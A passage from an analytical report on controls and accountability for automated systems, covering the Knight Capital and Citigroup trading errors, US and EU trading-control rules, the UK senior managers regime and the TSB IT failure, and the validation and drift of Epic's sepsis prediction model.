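| 10 minutes | $102 million | $23 million |
| 20 minutes | $204 million | $91 million |
| 30 minutes | $307 million | $204 million |
| 44 minutes | $450 million | $440 million |

In the second version, the last minute alone cost about $20 million. This is only a guess at how the loss grew over time, but the botched repair supports it, because it caused more servers to send the wrong orders. In either version, reading the emails and fixing the eighth server before 9:30 would have prevented the entire $460 million loss.

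Faster human review would have been a poor substitute. With the review cost and fault rate from the earlier example, the interval formula gives one check every seven and a half minutes. At that rate, the average fault would still cost $38 million.

An automatic limit could have stopped the orders far sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions were building up. Those positions grew by about $148 million a minute on average, so they would have passed the limit in roughly a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to the router, so the orders kept going out.

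A limit on the size of each order would have been useless here, because the average execution was for about 100 shares and only the total was abnormally large. The SEC suggested another simple check, comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it.

### Citigroup and the $444 billion basket

At Knight the software malfunctioned. At Citigroup a person made a mistake, and the firm's systems stopped most of it but not all.

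Two UK regulators investigated. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority supervises the safety of large banks and investment firms. Their *Final Notices* (both 2024) give nearly the same account.

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in the UK, a trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The order screen had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so this created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

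A price feed was down, so the program used −1 as the price of a unit. Multiplying the number of units by this price gave −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. The trader checked only this figure, although other fields on the screen showed the true total.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. Sixty-five of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all with one click. One soft block, at the bottom of the list, concerned the total value of the basket, which the firm called "wave notional". Without the price feed, the warning read only "Wave notional cannot be found". A second pop-up gave the correct total for the remaining orders, $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

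| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader enters it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stop part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system rejects orders because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Trading system suspends orders after it has begun to sell | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders still free to trade until the trader cancels | 42 | $24.6 billion |
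| Shares actually sold | – | $1.4 billion |

The trading system was spreading the sales over the rest of the day. Even so, an index of European shares outside the UK fell by just over 4% within five minutes.

Two teams were supposed to notice the orders. The desk that normally monitored them was short of staff and, because of planned leave, had handed over at 08:48 to a desk that usually looked after clients' orders. In the six seconds from 08:56:40, the system generated 284 alerts for orders above $25 million each. The covering desk escalated none of them. It called other trading desks and checked newswires to find out why the market was falling, because clients were asking.

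The second team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, received no reply, and followed up four hours later.

By then the trader had already dealt with the problem. At 09:07 the trader checked a risk screen, expecting a positive exposure of about $1.1 billion, and saw a negative exposure of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader went back to the order, found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled everything at 09:10:30.

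Detection thus took about ten minutes, and stopping the orders took another three and a half. Citigroup lost $48 million, or about $3.5 million per minute of selling. If the trader had not looked, and the sales had continued at their average pace until the 09:31 email, the firm would have sold another $2 billion of shares.

Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since May 2013. By 2022 the block was set at $4 billion, so it would have rejected the London basket. The London desk had no such block until 13 May 2022, eleven days after the incident.

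The firm had been warned many times that its controls were weak. In August 2020 its internal auditors reported that nobody was checking whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks in the same order system. Three months later they tested 31 controls in the trader's business area, 28 of them manual, and judged only 61% of the controls effective. The Prudential Regulation Authority had repeatedly raised concerns about the firm's controls since 2018.

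### The controls, step by step

The US Market Access Rule, Rule 15c3-5, covers brokers with direct access to an exchange. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), and most of it had applied for more than a year when Knight's router failed. The EU's technical standard, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), took effect in January 2018. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU, and it is still in the FCA Handbook.

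Under the EU standard, a firm must test a trading algorithm away from the live system before release, and a person chosen by senior management must authorise the release. The firm must record who made each material change and who approved it. It must also set limits in advance on the algorithm's orders, positions and number of markets. The US rule is much less specific, but the SEC still held that releasing code without a proper check breached Knight's general duty to maintain sensible controls.

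Before an order goes out, software checks it against preset limits and rejects it if it fails. Under the US rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3-5* (2011), a broker's controls should reject orders that would take a customer or the firm itself past a credit or capital threshold, orders with an unreasonable price or size, and apparent duplicates.

The EU standard lists similar limits on price, value and volume, and adds one on the number of messages a firm sends. It also requires a throttle that switches the system off after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This control would have been well suited to Knight's fault. If a firm wants to let a blocked order through, its risk managers must verify the order and a designated person must authorise it. By contrast, Citigroup's soft blocks let the trader who had made the mistake dismiss the warnings.

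The European Commission requires both the trader and an independent risk team to monitor the algorithm in real time during trading. Their systems must generate an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it. Knight lost an average of about $850,000 every five seconds.

The five-second rule applies to generating an alert. The people who receive the alert must act "as soon as possible" but have no fixed deadline, so a firm could meet the five-second rule every time and still respond far too late. Citigroup's systems produced 284 alerts in six seconds, but the monitoring team took more than half an hour to send one email.

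The EU standard requires a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of a firm's unexecuted orders in an emergency. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from, because otherwise it can only stop everything. The US rule does not mention a kill switch, although the SEC criticised Knight for giving staff no guidance on when to disconnect a system.

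A kill switch at Knight would still have left the firm with the positions it had already taken. Cancelling orders helped more at Citigroup, because the algorithm traded slowly and $24.6 billion of orders could still have been executed.

The US rule requires a broker to review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive to certify that the controls comply with the rule. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, a page from the US brokerage industry's own regulator, describes periodic testing as the basis for this certificate. The EU standard requires an annual self-assessment and a validation report, which internal auditors check and senior managers approve. As part of this, the firm tests its systems at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

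In March 2012, Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. The omission was a drafting error that the chief executive had not noticed, and correcting it would probably not have stopped the router. The reviews behind the certification were a bigger problem, because Knight's staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked without asking what would happen if the router itself went wrong.

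In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks had used leftover test data to quote live prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that problem but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

| Control | Knight in 2012 | Citigroup in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and release | No second check of the new code | Tested each system separately, but not how orders flowed between them |
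| Limit on the total | Required by law; Knight had a $2 million account limit but had not connected it | In New York since 2013, missing in London |
| Limits on single orders | Present in earlier systems, inadequate in the router | Present, but $2 billion an order was too high |
| Real-time alerts | None from PMON; staff ignored 97 emails | Worked, but one team did not act and the other's filter hid most of them |
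| Emergency stop | Not explicitly required; no guidance on when to disconnect | Trader cancelled the orders after several attempts |
| Annual review | Took place but overlooked the router | Found many weaknesses, but missed an outdated price limit |

The outdated limit in the last row suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. Staff had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the incident. At 15%, the limit suspended only eight of the orders. The FCA concluded that a 5% limit would have suspended more of them and reduced the amount sold.

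### Who paid

Knight bore its own trading loss and paid a $12 million penalty, equal to about 70 seconds of that loss. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. It also made Knight hire an independent consultant to review its controls. Knight's orders gave some other investors worse prices and some better ones.

Citigroup's fines were larger than its trading loss. It paid £27.8 million to the FCA and £33.9 million to the Prudential Regulation Authority, each after a 30% discount for settling. The FCA based its fine on the relevant desks' revenue since May 2013, the month the New York desk got its block. This seems a sensible way to fine a firm for leaving out a control it already used elsewhere.

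Regulators imposed all three penalties on firms. The SEC did not make Knight's chief executive a party to its order, despite the defective certificate. The two UK notices do not name any manager either, although UK rules also allow regulators to pursue senior managers.

### What regulators found later

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money. The FCA found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten. Many ran the final check on an internal server, so an order that breached a limit could not leave the firm. The firms also released new algorithms gradually, often starting with small pilot trades.

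The weaknesses mostly concerned people and paperwork. At some firms it was unclear who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff did not understand them well. Some tests covered too narrow a range of market conditions. Firms that used another company's algorithms relied on that company's simulations, and some had a poor understanding of how it had developed the algorithms. The FCA asked two firms to formally attest that they would make progress, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

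The result for pre-trade controls is encouraging, but the FCA relied largely on the firms' own assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings. Knight's staff had also concluded from their own assessment that the firm's controls satisfied the rule.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* in February 2026. It drew on a 2024 review of pre-trade controls, which Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps* describes as a response to the 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. (Citigroup's mistaken sales included shares in Sweden, Denmark, Finland and Norway.) The briefing covers pre-trade controls, testing, governance and outsourcing, and ESMA (2026) says it "also touches upon" AI. The law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* points out that the briefing is not binding.

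Trading counts as algorithmic if a computer algorithm sets any single parameter of an order, even when people intervene, according to JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, a legal summary. (Software that only routes an order or processes it after the trade does not count.) If an AI agent chooses the size of a trade and a person then approves it, the firm would therefore still need the limits, alerts and kill switch.

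### Are automatic limits better than people watching?

Citigroup's case offers the clearest comparison of automated controls and human monitoring, because both applied to the same basket. Hard blocks and suspensions stopped about $411 billion of the $444 billion, or 93%, while the two monitoring teams stopped none of it. At Knight, people watched the positions grow but could not find the cause in time. The $2 million limit would have tripped almost at once if it had been connected.

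But it was a trader who ended the Citigroup incident. Without relying on alerts, the trader noticed that one number differed from what they expected and knew which order to investigate. The automatic limits had not stopped the last $24.6 billion of orders, and the algorithm might have gone on selling them all day. Because it was selling slowly, the trader had time to intervene. If it had sent the whole amount to the market at once, checking the risk screen at 09:07 would have been too late. Slowing a system down can therefore make human oversight more useful, which firms can easily forget when they treat limits and people as alternatives.

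Automatic limits can also fail without anyone noticing. In January 2021 Citigroup switched off a check that it thought was redundant. Because of a software bug, this also disabled the control that blocked duplicate orders. In May the firm sent an exchange more than a million orders for a single stock at about 600 a second, which implies a duration of around half an hour. The exchange noticed before Citigroup, whose monitoring staff had relied on notifications that the disabled control did not send.

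People can also loosen a limit that gets in their way. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes without the required approval to the maximum trade size in a system that quoted prices to clients. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, and the traders did not know they needed approval, so this was probably more careless than ill-intentioned. But Citigroup had the same weakness as Two Sigma, where a modeller could edit the settings that were supposed to constrain him.

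A limit can also work as intended and still cause a loss. In May 2018 a Citigroup desk tried to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, to move a client's holding from another bank. Each order exceeded the exchange's €20 million limit, so the exchange rejected both. Staff saw the rejected purchase, split it and resent 2 million shares in time, but they did not see the rejected sale until the closing auction was over. The one-sided purchase pushed up the price and cost the firm $2.7 million.

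Enforcement cases are also a skewed sample, because regulators rarely write at length about a limit that worked or a clerk who spotted a mistake and reported it. So two famous incidents cannot show how often each method succeeds.

They do support a narrower claim: when harm happens fast and a firm can measure it, a limit on total harm that can block the next action works better than a person watching a screen. Someone still has to choose the limit, check that it is switched on and review it when conditions change. People are better suited to these jobs, which don't have to be finished within seconds.

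### Agent tasks without a number to limit

Some AI agents do work similar enough to trading that firms could use the same controls. The payment-disputes agent from the earlier example could have limits on the size of each refund, the total refunded in a day and the number of refunds per minute. The daily limit is probably the most important, because an agent that wrongly approves thousands of $40 refunds would pass every check on single refunds, much as Knight's 100-share orders could pass checks on single orders. The bank could also compare refunds paid with disputes received, as the SEC suggested for orders.

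Firms can similarly cap the number of emails an agent sends, records it deletes or purchases it makes. These caps are cruder because the harm depends on what the email or record contains. A cap of a hundred emails an hour would not prevent the serious harm an agent does by sending one customer's medical details to a stranger.

A list of permissions, which can be enforced automatically without a numerical limit, may work better there. The Market Access Rule also requires brokers to block orders from people who are not permitted to trade a particular security. An agent might similarly be allowed to write only to the customer whose case it is handling, or to read a database but not delete from it.

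Neither approach helps much when the agent's job is to make a judgement, such as summarising a loan file, advising a customer about a pension or deciding whether a complaint suggests fraud. A summary may be the right length, go to the right person and arrive on time, but leave out a borrower's second mortgage. The bank can track the share of complaints the agent sends to the fraud desk and investigate if it suddenly drops, but somebody has to read the individual files to find a handful of serious mistakes among thousands of sound decisions.

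## Naming a responsible person: the UK senior managers regime and the TSB case

UK regulators fined Citigroup without naming any of its managers, but they can penalise individual executives for failures in the areas they run. Since March 2016 the Senior Managers Regime has required banks to decide in advance who is responsible for what. Its closest precedent for an AI failure is an ordinary IT project that went wrong at the retail bank TSB in April 2018 and led to a personal fine for the executive in charge of technology.

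### How the regime works

The regime began with banks and now covers most firms the FCA regulates. It applies to people in senior management functions, which are roles that need a regulator's approval, such as chief executive or chief risk officer. A catch-all function covers the most senior person in charge of an area if they hold no other such role.

Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what that person is accountable for. A bank also keeps a map of how these responsibilities fit together, which should make gaps visible. Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that their area complies with the rules. They can delegate the work, but they remain accountable for overseeing it.

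To act against a senior manager, a regulator must prove more than a failure at the firm. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, it can act if the manager broke a conduct rule or was knowingly concerned in the firm's breach. It can also act under the "duty of responsibility" if it shows that the firm broke a requirement, that the manager was responsible for the activity at the time, and that the manager did not take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. The burden of proof is on the regulator. Parliament had legislated to put it on the manager, but dropped the idea in 2016.

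The regulator does not have to prove dishonesty or recklessness. Unreasonable carelessness is enough, and that was the finding in the TSB case.

### TSB's failed migration

TSB had 5.2 million customers and ran on computer systems rented from its former owner, Lloyds. After the Spanish bank Sabadell took it over, TSB decided to move to a new platform that Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, would build and operate. SABIS relied on 85 other suppliers, and TSB had no direct contracts with them for this work.

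Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, managed the migration and was responsible for the relationship with SABIS, whose Spanish arm he had previously run. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) described what happened in its 2023 final notice to him.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September–October 2017 | TSB postpones the migration planned for November. Executives, including Abarca, report faults in services that have already moved |
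| January 2018 | Risk staff warn that migrating in April would mean departing from three of the 15 principles meant to limit risk |
| 4–5 April | SABIS asks its critical suppliers to confirm they are ready. Three of the four do so by the next day, and SABIS sends TSB a letter of confirmation |
| 10 April | The fourth confirmation arrives on the day the board meets to decide whether to give up its fallback option |
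| 17 April | Abarca attests that SABIS is ready |
| 18 April | The board receives a 972-page memo recommending the migration |
| 20–22 April | TSB migrates, and its services start failing almost immediately |
| 10 December | The disruption ends |

The customer data moved successfully, but the new platform had faults in its configuration, capacity and code. Online, mobile and telephone banking failed, all 550 branches had problems, and the disruption affected 1.9 million customers. TSB could not realistically go back to the Lloyds system.

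TSB noticed the failure immediately after the migration, but it had missed a better opportunity to act six months earlier. The October report had traced some faults in the early services to configuration errors that testing had not caught, and had found that recovery was too slow. TSB never formally reassessed whether SABIS could handle the rest of the migration.

The letter from SABIS was weak evidence. Some tests were unfinished, and SABIS wrote that it felt "comfortable" they would reveal no cause for concern. All but one of the suppliers' confirmations came with outstanding tasks or tests. The PRA described the assurances as, to some extent, "forward looking statements of good intention or expectation".

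Abarca's attestation dealt with SABIS in a single paragraph, ending "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board's papers did not include the letter. The PRA found that he had relied too heavily on the letter, without asking for an update or checking whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers' answers. The PRA accepted that he had been instrumental in postponing the migration in 2017, but concluded that his conduct fell "outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his job.

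TSB was fined £48.65 million and paid customers £32.7 million in redress, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*. The FCA imposed £29.75 million of the fines and the PRA £18.9 million. The PRA based Abarca's fine on 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, which gave £116,600, and reduced it by 30% because he settled. He paid £81,620, or about 38 days' income.

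The regulators fined the bank on 20 December 2022, four years and eight months after the migration. Abarca's fine followed on 13 April 2023, just under five years after the migration.

That is a long time in AI. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on AI in retail finance commissioned by the FCA's board, reports more than 20 new frontier models between late 2025 and July 2026. An investigation that took as long would probably concern a model the provider had long since replaced. The manager would need to have kept the test results, model version and instructions from the day of the decision, because nobody could recreate them later.

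### Relying on a provider's word about a model

A bank that rents a language model often gets a letter like the one from SABIS, perhaps with a statement that the new version is more accurate and that the provider has tested it thoroughly. How much should this reassure the responsible manager?

Suppose the manager thinks there is a 70% chance that the new version is ready for sorting the bank's complaints. The provider would send a confident statement 95% of the time if the model were ready, and 80% of the time if it were not, because it believes in its product and has not seen the bank's complaints. After the statement arrives, the probability that the model is ready is

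(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 73%.

The statement raises the probability that the model is ready by three percentage points. Suppose the bank instead tests the model on its own past complaints, and an unready model would pass only 20% of the time. With the other figures unchanged, a pass raises the probability to 92%. The numbers are invented, but a manager can't learn much from a letter that the supplier would send whether or not the model was ready.

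The TSB case suggests that a manager should ask which tests the provider has finished, read the caveats, and get an updated answer if the first one described work still to be done. Trouble with an earlier version is a reason to reassess the provider before extending the model to more tasks. The board should see the evidence as well as the manager's opinion of it. A well-drafted contract does not replace any of this, since the PRA held that a bank's actual oversight must match what was intended in the contract.

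The comparison has limits. SABIS belonged to the same group as TSB and was building a platform for it, so Abarca could have pressed for more information. A small bank may get no useful answer from an AI company with millions of customers. The bank can still run its own tests on the model, restrict what the model may do or decline to use it, and a regulator could reasonably ask why it did none of these. The case also rested on the PRA's outsourcing rules, which may not apply in the same way to every purchase of a model. Because Abarca settled, no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning.

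### Who answers for an AI agent?

The FCA does not plan a senior management function for AI. Responsibility stays with the existing functions, and delegating a task to an algorithm does not dilute it, according to BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025), a law firm's summary of the FCA's position. For the payment-disputes agent from the earlier example, a bank might divide responsibility like this:

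| Part of the agent | Senior manager responsible | What a regulator might ask after a run of bad refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, refund limits and case reviews | Head of operations | Who approved the instruction to close cases within a day, and who checked the refunds afterwards? |
| Access to payment systems, logs and kill switch | Chief information officer | Did the logs record the instructions and model version, and did the kill switch work? |
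| Independent validation | Chief risk officer | Did anyone independent test the agent, and could they restrict its use? |
| The model, supplied by an outside provider | Whoever manages the relationship with the provider | What did the bank ask about updates, and how did it check the answers? |

The table omits the provider's executives because the regime does not normally cover them. The Treasury can designate a very important supplier as a "critical third party", which puts its services to the financial sector under regulators' direct oversight. As Mills points out, this complements the bank's own responsibilities and does not replace them.

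The division works well if one part clearly fails, but less well if the new instruction and a provider's update are each harmless alone and produce bad refunds together. All four managers could then show that their own part had worked. The bank would do better to make one person, most naturally the head of operations, answerable for the refunds as a whole, and hold the others to account for their own controls.

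At TSB, Abarca shared responsibility for the outsourcing rules with another senior manager, but the division of duties expressly made him responsible for SABIS. Grant Thornton's *Mills Review*, a consultancy's commentary, predicts that most or all senior managers will have some responsibility for overseeing AI, which firms must record in their statements of responsibilities. If each statement mentions only "AI oversight", the statements will not make it easier to identify the person responsible for a particular agent.

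### The argument over guidance

The FCA considers its existing rules sufficient. In December 2025 its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, ruled out AI-specific rules because the technology changes "every three to six months", BCLP reports. Another FCA executive, David Geale, has said that individuals in financial firms are "on the hook" for harm to consumers through AI.

The House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the regulators' "wait-and-see" approach to AI, according to *AI in financial services* by the law firm HFW. The committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, asked the FCA for guidance on how its rules apply to AI and on senior managers' accountability for harm. It also called for stress tests for AI-related shocks and the designation of major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties. The committee cannot compel the regulators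 to do any of this. It gave the FCA until the end of 2026 to explain what level of assurance it expects from senior managers, according to *SMCR AI agents senior manager accountability*, a blog post by the software vendor Aveni.

Hardly anyone wants to scrap the regime, and no firm that gave evidence to Mills argued for changing its model of accountability. Firms wanted to know what "reasonable steps" means when a model changes often and the bank controls only part of it. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, a response from an industry body, reports that some of the body's members wanted worked examples, while others wanted clarification only where there was evidence of a clearly defined problem.

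The Mills Review, published in July 2026, gives the most useful account of where the difficulty begins. It describes five roles for the person using AI:

- **Operator:** uses AI as a tool
- **Collaborator:** works alongside it
- **Consultant:** receives its recommendations and decides
- **Approver:** authorises actions it has prepared
- **Observer:** monitors it as it acts within limits

Mills considers the regime effective for the first three. Oversight becomes harder when the human is an approver (in the loop). When the human is an observer (on the loop), a manager may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control.

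Mills made seven recommendations. The most relevant is that the FCA should monitor the move towards autonomous systems and clarify how its accountability rules apply. Another calls for a framework for authorising and identifying AI agents and establishing accountability for them. The rest cover the boundary of FCA regulation, coordination between regulators, technical assessment of AI models, the FCA's own use of AI, and a free public service for financial guidance. CMS's *The Mills Review*, a law firm's analysis, says that how "reasonable steps" applies is still an open question.

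On 19 October the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice. Among other things, the FCA warned about "overreliance" on AI providers (O'Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*, 2026). The PRA had found something similar at TSB. But David Rundle, a lawyer at BCLP, thought the publication did little to clarify what regulators expect (Investment Week, *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, 2026). On 24 November the FCA also published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which is for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

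Meanwhile the government is simplifying the regime. A bill to remove its more prescriptive requirements from the Act was before the House of Lords in July, according to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026). With less paperwork, a clear account of reasonable steps becomes more important.

No UK regulator appears to have sanctioned a senior manager over an AI system. *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders*, an article by the recruitment firm FD Capital, reported in mid-2026 that no enforcement case had set a precedent. The nearest cases are Abarca's, which concerned conventional software, and that of Two Sigma's modeller, whom US prosecutors charged with interfering with models rather than failing to oversee them.

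Outside finance, a court in Arizona sentenced the safety driver of an Uber test car to three years' probation in 2023, after the car had killed a pedestrian in 2018. Prosecutors had decided not to charge Uber.

### Does naming someone improve care, or just assign blame?

The case for naming someone is that people easily neglect shared responsibility. A manager who knows they will answer for a failure has a reason to ask awkward questions and to delay a launch. Mills adds that personal accountability can restrain a firm that might otherwise treat fines as a cost of growing quickly. An executive can't pass damage to their reputation on to shareholders as easily as a bank can pass on a fine.

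The TSB case is weak evidence that naming a responsible person prevents failures. Abarca had a clear statement of responsibilities, and TSB's risk register named him as the owner of the risk that the migration would cause instability. The bank also had more than 40 reports from outside consultants. None of this led to a proper check of SABIS's readiness. The regime may have prevented other failures, but those would not appear in final notices.

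The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish made the best-known objection in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a person working with an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failure, despite having little control over it, which protects the system and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident, where operators took much of the blame although a control-room light had misled them about whether a valve was closed. The Uber driver's case raises the same concern, even though she had been neglecting the road.

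Abarca does not fit this description well. He was a highly paid executive who ran the programme, had helped to postpone it once and could have advised the board to wait again. The regime is aimed at people like him so that blame does not stop with the technician who missed a server or the clerk who clicked OK.

The objection is stronger when a bank puts an executive in charge of an agent built on someone else's model. HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that some in the industry consider it unduly burdensome to hold managers accountable for AI they do not fully understand. The FCA replies that it is reasonable to expect a senior manager to understand it. PA Consulting's *Is agentic AI the greatest test of the SMCR so far* responds that the regime already allows for delegation, outsourcing and complex technology, and has never required managers to do everything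 themselves.

These replies are persuasive if the manager can refuse to launch the agent, limit what it does and pay for proper testing. Someone with those powers has meaningful control even without understanding how the model works internally, just as an airline executive can ground a plane without being able to build its engine. The replies are much less persuasive if the chief executive has already promised the launch and the manager has no budget for tests. The "reasonable steps" test should protect that manager, who would be judged against what someone in the same position could have done, but perhaps only after years of investigation.

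Managers may also respond by protecting themselves. TSB's executives signed identical attestations, except that Abarca's had the extra paragraph about SABIS, which the PRA later used against him. A cautious executive might wrongly conclude from this that it is safer to write less. The PRA also penalised Abarca for checks he had not made, and leaving out the paragraph would not have made up for them. But a bank that wants honest warnings about an agent should make sure that the person responsible for it can tell the board "I don't know whether this is ready" without losing their job.

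## Medical AI: sepsis alerts, device reports and drift after approval

TSB took its supplier's word that a new platform was ready. Many US hospitals similarly trusted a supplier's model for predicting sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. Epic Systems, whose patient-record software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released the model in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, often without testing it on their own patients. In 2021, researchers at one of them published a large test in which it performed poorly.

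### The Epic model before the pandemic

The first version of the model combined patient data, such as vital signs and laboratory results, into a score from 0 to 100. The weights were the same in every hospital, but each hospital chose the threshold above which a score triggered an alert.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the outcomes of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The study measured discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

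| | Epic's own development | Michigan's test |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems, 2013–2015 | 38,455 hospital stays in one health system, December 2018 to October 2019 |
| Definition of sepsis | Billing codes | Clinical signs, not billing codes alone |
| AUC | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 |

At a threshold of 6, the model detected only a third of the sepsis cases, although it raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. About one in eight of those stays involved sepsis. The alerts also gave staff little new information. Only 183 of the 2,552 sepsis patients had an alert and had not received antibiotics promptly, or one such patient for every 38 stays with an alert.

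The two definitions of sepsis explain part of the gap. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports one researcher's view that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that billing codes alone were too imprecise to matter to patients. A billing code records that a patient had sepsis but is a poor guide to when it began. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection.

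Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would reduce false positives. A higher threshold would also lower the share of sepsis cases the model catches to less than a third. Changing the threshold can't improve the AUC, which is calculated across all possible thresholds.

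### What changed when COVID-19 arrived

In spring 2020 Michigan's nurses reported that the model was producing too many alerts. The hospital paused the alerts in April, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, using a threshold of 6 and counting at most one alert per patient per day.

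| Week starting (days after first COVID-19 case) | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −21 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 28 | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

Between the first row and the week starting on day 21, the number of patients fell by 35% but the number of alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the patients who remained were sicker on average. If the drop had consisted entirely of patients without alerts, the share with alerts would have risen from 9% to 14%. The rest of the rise, to 21%, must have come from additional alerts.

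A Shewhart chart of the share of patients with an alert would have given roughly two weeks' warning before Michigan paused its alerts in the fourth week. With the eight weeks before the first case as a baseline, the chart's upper limit is about 10.3%, and the share passed it in the second week. A chart of the number of alerts would have given almost no warning, because its limit on the same baseline is about 1,047 a day, which the hospitals did not pass until the fourth week. This comparison somewhat overstates the chart's advantage over the nurses, because figures from 24 hospitals are smoother than one hospital's, and the nurses must have noticed the problem before the pause.

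Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts became less accurate. Some of the extra alerts may have been correct, since many COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill. But even accurate alerts might not have helped, because hospitals had designed their responses mainly for bacterial sepsis.

### Weak from the start, or drifted?

The pandemic can't explain the AUC of 0.63, because Michigan's test ended in October 2019. The model might have drifted earlier, between the 2013–2015 data and its release, but differences between hospitals seem more important. Earlier tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis,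 more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

Monitoring for drift would not have found this weakness, because a chart comparing the model with its own past performance would have shown 0.63 every month and raised no alarm. Michigan needed to validate the model on its own patients before the launch and to monitor it when the patients changed in 2020.

Staff could also notice false alerts more easily than missed cases. Nurses receive every false alert and soon tire of them, but a doctor who recognises sepsis without the software's help has little reason to check whether it missed the case. This probably explains why the hospital reacted to the extra alerts within weeks, while evidence that the model missed two-thirds of cases did not appear until 2021.

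### The second version

Epic released a new version in November 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can train it on its own past patients. Epic also replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on suspected infection and signs of organ failure, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems between 2023 and 2025. The old version kept running silently in the background, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients. The new one did better everywhere, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. To compare the four systems, they set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases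 it was tested on:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The thresholds differ so much that a hospital can't safely copy another's. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have missed many more cases.

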